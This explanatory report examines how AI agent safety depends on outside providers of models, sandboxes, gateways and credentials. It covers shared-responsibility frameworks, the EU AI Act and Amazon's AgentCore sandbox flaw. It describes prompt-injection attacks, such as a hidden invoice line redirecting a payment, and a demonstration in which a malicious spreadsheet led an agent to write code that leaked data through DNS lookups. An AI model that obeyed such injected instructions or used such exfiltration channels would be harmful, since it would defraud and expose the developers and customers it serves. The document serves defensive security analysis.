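# AI agent safety that depends on outside infrastructure providers

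## The parts of an AI agent that other companies run

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and acts through software tools to finish a task. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the job or needs a person to decide something. Businesses use agents to write and run code, manage files and complete jobs that span several applications. The developer, meaning the organisation that builds an agent, often runs only some of its parts. It may rent the model, the machine on which code runs and a web browser from three different outside companies, called providers. Many of the safeguards that keep an agent from doing damage are part of the providers' systems, so the developer depends on work that it often cannot inspect.

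Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four components in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. The model supplies the intelligence. The harness consists of the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates, though engineers also use the word for the software loop that calls the model and carries out its requests. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. All four matter for safety because an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

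This picture sorts the parts by function and leaves open who operates them. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report by Liu, divides them more finely into eight layers, including one for routing model calls and managing keys. A different company can run almost any of these. OpenAI's Agents API, a service for building agents, is one example. According to Blaxel's *OpenAI Agents API*, OpenAI manages the agent, the model calls and the session record, Blaxel supplies the computer that runs the agent's commands, and the developer's application defines the task. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* lists ten companies that can fill Blaxel's role.

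### From invoice to payment

A developer might build an agent that reads a supplier's invoice on a website, checks the sums with a short program and files the payment. The developer might also rent every part of the agent that it can.

The harness first sends the task to a model through a model API, the network service that accepts text and returns the model's reply. The model's provider trains the model to recognise malicious instructions and monitors traffic for attacks. Many developers put a gateway between the agent and one or more model APIs. The gateway passes on the agent's requests and often holds the API keys, so it is a good place to cap spending, keep logs and cut off an agent that misbehaves.

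The model then sends a request to open the invoice. A hosted browser, which the agent controls remotely, opens the page on a provider's machine. Any malicious code on the page runs there instead of on the developer's network.

In a prompt injection attack, an agent mistakes text in a page, file or message for instructions. For example, someone might hide a line in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to how language models work. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by passing data in a form that the database never treats as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it receives the instructions and the invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. David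 C concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection entirely, and should put their effort into deterministic safeguards. These are fixed rules in ordinary software that limit what a fooled agent can do, such as a payment system's rule that rejects unknown payees.

Models have become much harder to fool since that warning of December 2025. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for injection through outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports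 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted direct injection well, but that attackers did better through tools and external content, which would include invoices. After a run of 6,000 failed injection attempts, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that the training works but still advised against any deployment where one successful attack could do irreversible damage. That advice seems right for payments, which are hard to recover.

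To check the sums, the model writes a short program and the harness runs it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent's code away from other systems. The main safeguard is isolation, which means that code inside the sandbox cannot read or change anything outside it except through deliberate openings. A hosted provider also has to isolate its customers, called tenants, from each other because they share its systems. A flaw could expose one tenant's invoices to another tenant's code. Developers can also undo isolation themselves by letting agents share an environment. OpenAI warns that such agents can reach the same files and credentials.

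A sandbox can also restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves it. Injected code that reads every invoice on file achieves little if it cannot send them anywhere. OpenAI's self-hosted arrangement needs outbound access to just two addresses, both OpenAI's own. Real jobs tend to need more, and data could leave through any extra address. Many need access to a package registry, a public service from which programs download ready-made code, such as a library for reading PDF files. The registry keeps a record of versions and can withdraw a malicious one. But a package runs *inside* the sandbox with whatever access the sandbox has, so the sandbox's boundary does not protect against a bad package that the developer has let in. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, adds that a compromised tool can both run malicious code and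 return text that injects instructions into the model.

The agent's last step is the payment, for which it must prove that it may act for the developer. An identity service issues and checks the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why it matters where those credentials are kept. An early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service ran everything in one container, so code that Claude wrote ran beside the access tokens. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker with the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower powers, but noted that this relies on a guess about what an increasingly capable model cannot do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the tokens for outside services into a vault. A separate proxy fetches the right token and makes the call, so neither the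 sandbox nor the harness ever holds it.

The proxy protects the token but not the money, because it will attach a valid credential to any call the session may make, including a payment prompted by instructions injected into an invoice. The Frontier Model Forum points to a related gap in the common identity standards, which assume predictable software acting for a single known party, whereas an agent is not very predictable.

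Every handover along this route is a layer boundary, the point where one party's part passes data, permissions or control to another's. OpenAI's rules for keys show how a small mistake at a boundary can have serious consequences. The developer keeps an application key, which can start sessions and call the model, outside the sandbox. A separate environment key goes inside, where agent-written code can read it, but that key can only connect an environment. A developer who puts the application key in the sandbox by mistake gives its powers to any successful injection, even though every provider's system is working as designed. Cloud companies publish shared responsibility models to specify who is responsible for such details. The two 2026 incidents discussed later both involved more than one company's layer.

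### What the developer can set, see and only trust

The table assumes that a provider hosts each part. Exact settings vary from one provider to the next.

| Part | What the developer can configure | What it can observe | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Model name, instructions, tools on offer | Text sent and received, usage, errors | Which model answered; that nobody altered the reply |
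| Gateway | Routes, fallback models, spending limits, keys | Request logs and costs | That it passes text on unchanged and keeps the keys secret |
| Harness | Instructions, permissions, approval steps | The stream of events and tool calls | That permission checks run on every action |
| Hosted browser | Permitted sites, session length, logged-in accounts | Pages, screenshots, recordings if available | Custody of cookies and passwords; deletion afterwards |
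| Sandbox | Files, packages, credentials, network access | Commands, output, changed files | Isolation from other tenants; enforcement of egress rules |
| Package registry | Which packages and which exact versions | The downloaded files and the version history | That the publisher's account is secure and the release is honest |
| Identity service | Scope and lifetime of each credential, approvals | Logs of sign-ins and token use | Safe storage; that no one else can obtain a token |

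Most of what the developer observes comes from the provider's own logs, so the middle column is weaker than it looks. Some entries on the right are partly testable. A developer can try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox, and if the connection fails, the rule held for that address on that day. Isolation between tenants is much harder to test, because a proper test means attacking another customer. Even confirming which model is running can be difficult. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes professional testers who could not readily tell whether they were getting the stronger model or a lesser one under the same name. Liu similarly observes that harnesses differ most in things an outsider cannot see, such as the number of permission checks between a model's request and the action.

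The entries in the table change when the developer runs a vendor's software itself. AI Engineer (2026), reporting on a conference talk, describes three options that Anthropic sells. With the Messages API, Anthropic provides the model and the developer builds the agent loop and everything else. The Claude Agent SDK is a harness that the developer embeds in its own application and hosts. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic operates the harness, the sandbox, the credentials and the logs. OpenAI offers a similar choice. The developer's application runs the harness in the setup described in OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, and OpenAI runs it in the one described in *Architecture*.

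A developer that uses a hosted service has to keep trusting its operator, who can change the service at any time, while the developer sees only what it returns. A developer that runs the software itself can inspect it more closely, pin the version, monitor the process and block its network access. It still has to trust the vendor's release, though, and it takes on the patching and configuration that a host would have done. A gateway can be hosted or run by the developer, so the label "gateway" on an architecture diagram gives little indication of who could leak the keys. Running the harness also doesn't determine who runs the sandbox or how well it isolates the agent. For isolation, OpenAI refers developers to each sandbox provider's documentation.

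### When stacked safeguards fail together

No single safeguard on the route stops everything, so developers combine several. The Frontier Model Forum gives a good reason to use different kinds: models and harnesses fail in ways that are hard to predict, while fixed rules suit the execution environment and the tools, where they determine how much damage follows. The same injection might achieve little in a tightly restricted sandbox but steal data from an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials. The Forum also cites a rule of thumb that three capabilities are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three. If its developer removes the last by allowing payments and messages only to approved recipients, a successful injection can do far less.

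How much does stacking buy? Suppose an attack must get past three safeguards, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely, the chances multiply:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Engineers in older industries learned to distrust this calculation. Zio (2025), in lecture notes on nuclear risk analysis, warns that modern systems with many backups still fail because the backups fail together, and that analysts who ignore this grossly underestimate the risk. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several safeguards at once. A standard example is a power failure that stops two pumps on the same supply.

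The usual way to put a number on it is the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit to K. N. Fleming in 1975. The model splits the failures of each safeguard into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that all the safeguards share, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes peculiar to one. It also assumes that when a shared cause strikes, every safeguard fails. If each of n safeguards misses an attack with probability p, then the chance that all of them miss it is approximately

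βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term is the shared failure and the second is the coincidence of n separate ones. With p = 0.1, n = 3 and β = 0.2:

0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³ = 0.02 + 0.000512 ≈ 0.0205, or about 2%.

That is roughly twenty times the figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower the total only from 2.05% to 2.00%, whereas if the safeguards were independent, it would lower the total tenfold. Cutting β to 0.05 instead would lower the total to about 0.6%. Past a certain point, the developer reduces the risk much more by separating its existing safeguards than by adding another.

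The value 0.2 is illustrative, not measured. It is above the 1% to 10% range that Rausand and Lundteigen give for sensors and final elements under the safety standard IEC 61508, but below the 30% maximum in an older checklist they also give. These figures are for physical equipment. Software may well be worse, since identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to software in digital control systems and emphasizes finding what couples redundant components.

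Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. Typical couplings include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. Safeguards from one provider could share most of these. Suppose one company supplies the model, a filter that screens the model's inputs, and the sandbox. If the filter is a version of the same model, the same wording may fool both. One stolen administrator's password might give access to both the filter's settings and the sandbox's egress rules, and one faulty update might switch off both. If the provider's staff wrongly believe that a network is closed, they may also relax every safeguard that was there in case it was open.

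Another reason for caution is that the formula comes from equipment that breaks by chance, whereas attackers look for the shared weakness and can try again. If each try is independent, fifty tries give an attacker about a 5% chance of at least one success at a miss rate of 0.1%, and about a 65% chance at 2.05%.

Developers can avoid guessing β by testing the whole stack. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports such a test from May 2026. Attacks on an Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the added safeguards and in 0.5% with them. The 0.5% figure already includes the effect of any overlap between the model's weaknesses and those of the safeguards. However, it covers only the attacks in the test and only layers that Anthropic supplies. A developer who adds another company's sandbox and a third company's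 gateway would have to test that combination separately.

Buying from several companies should weaken some of the couplings, but it does not guarantee independence, because two sandbox providers may rent machines from the same cloud company or depend on the same open-source library. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid this kind of diversity because it adds complexity and makes human error more likely during maintenance. For an agent, the extra complexity is mostly at the boundaries between layers, where each new provider adds keys, defaults and assumptions that somebody has to get right.

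## How responsibility is divided on paper in cloud computing and AI

Cloud companies had to settle who secures what years before anyone rented out sandboxes for AI agents. Their shared responsibility models list which security duties belong to the provider and which to the customer. One of the best known is the *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Under it, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. Customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever they put there and how they configure it.

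The division of responsibility depends on what the customer rents. On a virtual machine from Amazon's EC2 service, AWS looks after the physical computer and the software that divides it among customers. The customer updates the operating system, maintains every program it installs and sets the firewall. With the storage service S3 or the database DynamoDB, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer manages its data, the encryption options and the permissions. With finished software, such as web-based email, the provider runs the application too, and the customer mostly decides who may use it and what goes into it. The industry calls these arrangements infrastructure, platform and software as a service, respectively.

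AWS also sorts individual safeguards by who carries them out. A customer inherits some outright, such as the physical security of the data centre. AWS calls others "shared", by which it means only that each party has its own part to do and can do it without the other. In patching, for instance, AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure and the customer fixes its own operating system and applications.

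The customer keeps the risk to its data no matter how little of the work it does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2025), a government guide for executives, includes the heading "You can't outsource risk".

AWS can divide responsibility fairly cleanly between itself and its customers because each is responsible for different layers of hardware and software. A customer's unpatched operating system doesn't change what AWS has to do about its hardware. In an AI agent, a sentence on a web page can pass through the browser, the harness and the model and become a command in the sandbox, so a weakness in one company's part often causes damage in another's. AWS had no AI version of its shared responsibility model in May 2026, when an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, proposed a model for AI in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026).

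### Five layers and one accountable party

According to the announcement by the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM all contributed to the framework, so some of the companies whose duties it defines helped write it. Earlier models, including Microsoft's, had three layers. The Coalition uses five, mainly so that legal compliance and model development each have an owner. Its matrix covers the three cloud arrangements and adds a column for platforms built specifically for agents. The customer's share in each case is as follows.

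| Layer | What it covers | Finished AI application | AI platform | Agent platform | Rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI business and usage | Legal compliance, policies, staff training | Shared | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| AI information | Data, and who or what may use it | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| AI application | The agent, its tools and its guardrails | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
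| AI platform | Services that host and run models | Shared | Shared | Shared | Customer |
| AI model provider | The model and its training data | None | Evaluating the model | Shared | Customer |

ChatGPT, for example, is a finished application, Amazon's Bedrock is an AI platform, and CrewAI Enterprise is an agent platform. The last column describes a company that runs a model itself on rented machines.

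The Coalition's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Yet eleven of the twenty cells above are "shared". The original matrix also has a row for the provider in every layer, and each cell in that row reads "provider-managed", even where the customer's cell reads "customer-owned". Taken literally, this means that both parties own the whole application layer on a rented machine. The appendix is clearer. It assigns the operating system, the model's serving software, the guardrails and the monitoring to the customer who rents machines, and computing power, storage and networking to the provider. The matrix shows roughly how much responsibility falls on the customer, but a developer would need the appendix to find out which tasks that includes.

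Separately from the layers, the Coalition defines eight personas, or kinds of actor:

- agentic platform and framework providers
- application developers
- data providers
- users
- AI system governance, such as risk officers and compliance teams
- model providers
- companies that serve models
- AI platform providers, which supply computing power and related services

One company can fill several of these personas. For its Agents API, OpenAI makes the model, serves it and operates the agent platform. One safeguard can also fall to two personas. The Coalition assigns sandboxing to the agentic platform provider, but secure containers and resource isolation to the platform provider. When OpenAI runs the agent and Blaxel supplies the computer, those two providers could be different companies, and the developer would have to ask which of them is responsible for a leak from the sandbox.

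### The rule applied to a prompt injection

The Coalition illustrates the rule with a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. A prompt injection gets past the guardrails, and the chatbot gives out personal data. Four parties then have something to answer for:

- The model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility to injection, and for describing known weaknesses in the model card, the document that accompanies a model.
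- The platform provider is accountable for protections in the infrastructure, such as isolation between tenants, that limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, the input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data.
- The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot could use, and having a procedure for incidents.

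The Coalition's scheme improves on the usual argument, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the tenant and the application team blames the limits of the model. All three can be right at once, but under the scheme each remains responsible for its own failures, even when another party has also failed.

Some of these assignments are easier to enforce than others, however. Because developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection, as David C points out, it is hard to hold a model provider to account for "susceptibility". Unless the parties agree on a threshold, such as a maximum success rate in a named test, they can enforce only the documentation part of the duty.

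The developer's duty is also closely related to the organisation's. The organisation decides which data the chatbot may reach, and the developer enforces that decision. If nobody made the decision, each can say it was waiting for the other.

The Coalition's table of who is responsible for each kind of text that reaches a model leaves a more awkward gap. On a platform service, the customer is responsible for the user's question and the system prompt, and the agentic provider is responsible for the prompts used to plan steps and call tools. Responsibility for retrieved documents is marked "shared", the only such entry in the table. The supplier's invoice would probably count as a retrieved document, so no single party would be responsible for instructions hidden in it.

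### Who answers for a tool call

The rule is harder to apply to tool execution, the step at which the harness carries out a request from the model, such as making a payment. The Coalition gives agentic platform providers "primary" responsibility for safety controls around tool execution and application developers a "supporting" one. This division fits the rule well enough if "primary" means accountable.

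But a matrix in the appendix reverses the order. It makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, the application's safety systems and the security of integrations, with the agentic provider in a supporting role. A payment tool is a connection to an outside system, and the check on who gets paid is a safety system. The matrix therefore makes the developer accountable for a bad payment, whereas the list of personas makes the platform company accountable.

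Dividing the work more finely resolves most of this. Elsewhere in the appendix, agentic providers implement the permission framework, developers implement the access boundaries and organisations define the business rules. So one party is accountable for each of these failures, as the rule requires: the agentic provider if its permission check fails to run, the developer if it never limited payments to approved payees, and the organisation if it approved a fraudulent supplier.

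Some failures still can't be clearly assigned to one party. Suppose the platform permits any tool call that has no rule, and its documentation mentions this briefly. The developer assumes that such a call fails. The permission check runs as its makers intended, the developer has configured everything it believed it had to, and the money goes to the wrong account. The persona list points to the platform company for this, while the matrix points to the developer. The Coalition words its rule in two ways, as one party per *component* and as one party per *activity*, and the difference matters here. The permission check is a component with an obvious owner, but making sure that both companies understand the default the same way is an activity that appears on neither company's list.

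The Coalition also openly abandons the rule for very independent agents. It grades autonomy from level 0, where the system only supplies information, to level 5, where the agent makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the user or organisation is primarily accountable for what the agent does. At levels 2 and 3, accountability shifts to the developer, and at levels 4 and 5, the agentic provider has "shared accountability" with the developer.

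This idea is sensible, since a person who approves each step can catch more than one who reads a log the next day. But it also lets a developer make the platform company partly accountable for an agent's behaviour without the company's agreement. For example, an invoice agent that waits for a person to approve its plan is at level 2, but it moves to about level 4 if the developer switches off the approval step. The Coalition recommends that organisations get contractual accountability clauses from agentic providers at level 5. These clauses seem just as necessary at level 4.

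### A final owner for every action

Four weeks later, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes cloud security guidance, published its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026), which instead starts from an existing catalogue, the AI Controls Matrix. The matrix distributes 247 control objectives, or statements of what a safeguard has to achieve, among five supply-chain roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider (roughly, a company that combines models and other services into a platform), application provider and AI customer.

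The catalogue is much more detailed than the Coalition's layers. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes objectives grouped into 18 domains, with an ownership entry for each objective and separate implementation guidance for each of the five roles. One objective concerns prompt injection. Another calls for a bill of materials for a service, from which a developer could learn that two of its suppliers depend on the same component. More than one party can be responsible for an item. In a walkthrough of the earlier version, which had 243 controls, Resilient Cyber found that some had a single owner and others were shared.

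Agent 3SRM, as set out in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), maps these assignments onto ten layers of an agent. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover the agent's capacity to act, its environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. The model also adds a party that the catalogue lacked, the Agent Owner, who has ultimate accountability for everything the agent does and cannot delegate it. If the invoice agent passes a currency conversion to another company's agent, and that agent passes part of the job to a third, a chain of accountability leads back to the invoice agent's owner.

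The Coalition's approach is probably more useful during an incident, because it specifies what each of four parties has to fix. It is also short enough for a small company to apply. The Alliance's catalogue is better for buying services, because a developer can ask a sandbox company whether it meets a numbered objective, which is harder to evade than a question about "the platform layer". But 247 objectives across ten layers is a lot of work for a developer with five staff.

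The Agent Owner role makes one party accountable for the whole system, including things that party can neither see nor change, such as whether a hosted sandbox really keeps tenants apart. The role may also weaken the owner's bargaining position, since a provider has less reason to accept a duty in a contract when a published standard already places final accountability on the customer. Still, the owner chose to deploy the agent, picked the providers and can switch the agent off, and nobody else in the chain can do all three. That is a good reason to hold the owner accountable for choosing a provider carelessly, but a weaker one when the provider hid the flaw or did not know of it.

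### When each part works and the combination fails

Critics of dividing duties by component argue that even a complete list of components leaves out what happens between them. SiliconANGLE, a trade publication, says that cloud computing divided responsibility by infrastructure layer, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. It calls for a model of accountability that covers the decisions and outcomes the chain produces. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) similarly observes that the roles in European law are simpler and more static than the real supply chains.

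For example, suppose a gateway company lets customers approve requests by network address, so that keys never have to enter the sandbox where an agent runs. Another company provides the sandbox and lets the agent run any code in it, since that is the purpose of a sandbox. If a developer connects the two and approves the sandbox's address, injected code can use every model the gateway can reach, at the developer's expense, without access to a key. Neither product has a defect, and both companies could show an auditor that their controls worked.

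Common-cause failures raise the same difficulty, because a table with one owner per safeguard has no row for a cause that several safeguards share.

The Coalition assigns the security of integrations to the application developer. It also tells organisations to set up a committee with a lead for each layer under an executive sponsor, rehearse incidents and test coordination with vendors. It asks for evidence for each assignment, including a kill switch test every month or after each deployment for the most autonomous agents, and an outside audit report for platform companies. The Alliance makes an Agent Owner answerable for the outcome, whichever parts combined to produce it.

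Both frameworks make somebody on the customer's side accountable for the combination, so the objection is wrong if it means that nobody is. But in the Coalition's template for the committee, the lead for the model layer comes from vendor management, so the model company has no seat. The developer accountable in the gateway example can read both companies' documentation and test the connection, but cannot inspect either company's systems and may not hear when one of them changes a default. A better version of the objection is that the frameworks give the job to the party with the least information. Adding another named owner would not help much with that, but a duty on providers to disclose the limits of their products would, as would a right to test those products.

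### Accountability, liability and the EU AI Act

Neither framework can create such a duty by itself. The Coalition states that its framework identifies who is accountable and leaves consequences, liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and an organisation's own policies. An accountable party is expected to explain and repair a failure, but a court may hold a different party liable and order it to pay.

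Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The passenger didn't have to work out whether the model, the guardrails or the data had failed. Any claim the airline might have had against a supplier would have depended on the contract between them.

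Companies' public pages on shared responsibility are a poor substitute for such a contract. Thoughtful AI, which sells AI agents, has a page that repeats some of AWS's sentences almost word for word. It states that the company and the customer take on responsibility for an agent's infrastructure "depending on the model", and that customers must work out how the division applies to them. Backslash Security, a security vendor, treats Anthropic's four-part description of an agent as a shared responsibility model with an owner for each part, though Anthropic sorted those parts by function. A customer who has lost money needs terms that state what the provider promised, what counts as a breach, and how much the provider will pay. Suppose a flaw in a sandbox costs a developer $200,000, and the developer pays the sandbox company $500 a month. If the contract limits damages to a year's fees, as is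 common, the developer recovers at most $6,000, even if the sandbox company was the only party accountable for isolation.

The law can also hold several parties liable for the same harm, which is the opposite of the Coalition's rule. Agent Liability EU, an explainer site with no named author, cites the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which lets an injured person recover compensation from any of the companies that contributed to the same damage. The directive only compensates individuals, so it would not help a business whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

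Article 25 of the EU AI Act comes closer to addressing what the developer lacks, because it deals with information. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service, which for an agent is usually the developer. Companies that sell the developer models or sandboxes are third-party suppliers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sorts the main actors under the Act into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A sandbox company is none of these, but it seems to fit under Article 25's broad wording about suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes".

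The text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, as amended in July 2026, contains three relevant rules on high-risk AI systems. This legal category includes many systems used in hiring or in judging creditworthiness.

A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that rebrands a system can use a contract to divide the work differently, but it still counts as the provider.

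Another rule requires the original provider in those cases to cooperate with the new one, which includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. A developer would ask for nearly the same things. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms of use might be enough.

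The rule for suppliers, which offers no such way out, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source tools offered to the public are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. This exemption would cover open-source gateway software and much of what a sandbox downloads from a package registry. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

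None of these duties applies yet. Article 25 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to a conference programme, IAPP's *AI High-risk Value Chain* (2025). Nine days before that date, the EU published a law postponing it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the law took effect three days after publication. Under that law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 25 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. The law also introduces fines for breaching Article 25's duties to cooperate and to have a written agreement.

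Even when it applies, the Act will leave gaps. Bregkou found a full counterpart in the Act for 50 of the Alliance's 247 control objectives, a partial one for 112 and none for 85, because the Act does not prescribe how to secure infrastructure. An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, so its developer would have no right under Article 25 to learn a sandbox company's known failure modes, now or in 2028, and would have to negotiate for that information.

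## Amazon's code sandbox and the promise of complete isolation

Developers who rent a sandbox learn most of what they know about its limits from the provider's documentation. In 2025, Amazon's documentation for its new agent sandbox incorrectly described one mode as having no external access. Code running in that mode could still send data out. A security company told Amazon about this in September 2025, and Amazon permanently fixed the problem in April 2026. Throughout, the sandbox kept customers' code isolated from one another's.

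### How a sandbox keeps customers apart

A hosted sandbox runs code from many customers on the same physical computers. How well it separates one customer's code from another's depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file or send data. Anyone who takes over the kernel controls every program running on it.

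A container is a group of ordinary programs whose view of the machine is restricted by the kernel. Each container has its own files and share of memory, but all the containers on a machine use the same kernel. Sharing a kernel lets containers start quickly and use few resources, but it also lets a customer's code make system calls directly to a kernel that other customers depend on. One serious bug in that kernel may be enough for the code to escape its container. Providers often add a filter, such as Linux's seccomp, to block system calls that the code should never need.

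gVisor, a system developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. This second kernel is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the host. An attacker would usually have to take over gVisor first and then find another flaw in the host kernel that those few requests can reach. In return, some programs run more slowly and a few do not run at all.

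A virtual machine gives each customer its own kernel. Virtualisation software on the host keeps the machines apart with help from the processor. Firecracker, which AWS developed, creates very small virtual machines, or microVMs, that start in a fraction of a second because they include hardly any simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over the kernel in a microVM still controls only that microVM.

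| Type of sandbox | What customers on one computer share | What an escape would usually require |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel and the hardware | One serious flaw in the host kernel or container software, or a careless setting |
| gVisor container | The host kernel, behind gVisor, and the hardware | A flaw in gVisor, then another in the host kernel |
| Firecracker microVM | The host's virtualisation software and the hardware | A flaw in Firecracker, the virtualisation software or the processor |

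One company may use several kinds of isolation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that code from the claude.ai chat service runs in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's own computer. Anthropic chose the stronger barrier for Cowork partly because office workers can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe. But security software used by the worker's company can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

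Amazon's sandbox uses Firecracker microVMs, but the company's documentation was not much help in placing it in this table. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, an overview from the preview period, mentions only a "containerized environment", which suggests the weakest of the three types. The researchers who found the network problem praised the use of microVMs and said that some other companies hosting agents offered weaker isolation.

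### Compute, network and permissions

Containers, gVisor and microVMs all protect the *compute* boundary, which stops code from breaking into the machine beneath it or into another customer's environment. A sandbox also needs a *network* boundary, set by its egress rules, and a *permission* boundary, which limits what the code can do with its credentials. On AWS, a role sets the permission boundary. A role is a named set of permissions, with temporary credentials, that a program can take on.

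Suppose the invoice agent's code runs in a flawless microVM, but the microVM has open internet access and a role that can read every file the company stores. Injected code could use the role to fetch the files and the network to send them away, all without escaping the microVM.

A role with fewer permissions would limit such a leak, but only a closed network protects data already inside the sandbox, such as the invoice.

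### The lookups that left Sandbox mode

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and its Code Interpreter is the sandbox where they execute code. AWS released a preview in July 2025 and the full version on 13 October (Gebala, 2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*). Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode allows access to the whole internet. VPC (virtual private cloud) mode connects the sandbox to a private network that the customer configures. Sandbox mode was the easy choice for customers who wanted to confine the code, and AWS promised that it provided "complete isolation with no external access".

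The security company BeyondTrust found that Amazon's sandbox mode did not provide complete isolation. To connect to a website by name, a computer first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system, or DNS. Sandbox mode blocked the connections but let the lookups through to the public internet, as *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) explains. Code in the sandbox could therefore hide data in the names it looked up, and an attacker's server could hide commands in the replies.

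BeyondTrust's first test shows that checking a sandbox from the inside can mislead. The researchers ran a command to contact their own server. The command appeared to fail, and only the server's records showed that the lookup had arrived. A developer who tested Sandbox mode by trying to open a web page would have concluded that the isolation worked.

To use this channel, an attacker first has to get code running in the sandbox. That is normally the hard part of an attack, but this service is designed to run code. In BeyondTrust's demonstration, a malicious spreadsheet led an agent to write the attacker's code. The researchers could then list the files in a test account and read fake customer records and keys. An attacker could also use a compromised package, as the sandbox came with more than 270 third-party packages.

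Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately reported the same problem to AWS. The timeline below combines both reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the problem to AWS |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces it |
| 13 October | AgentCore leaves preview |
| 22 October | AWS reproduces a full demonstration and acknowledges the impact |
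| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS says it has rolled the fix back "due to other factors"; Unit 42 makes its report |
| 23 December | AWS says it will change the documentation instead of fixing the problem |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 7 April | Unit 42 publishes its findings |
| 15 April | AWS closes the channel |

AWS released the full product more than a month after reproducing the first report. By then, BeyondTrust had not shown two-way control of the sandbox, but it had shown that data could get out.

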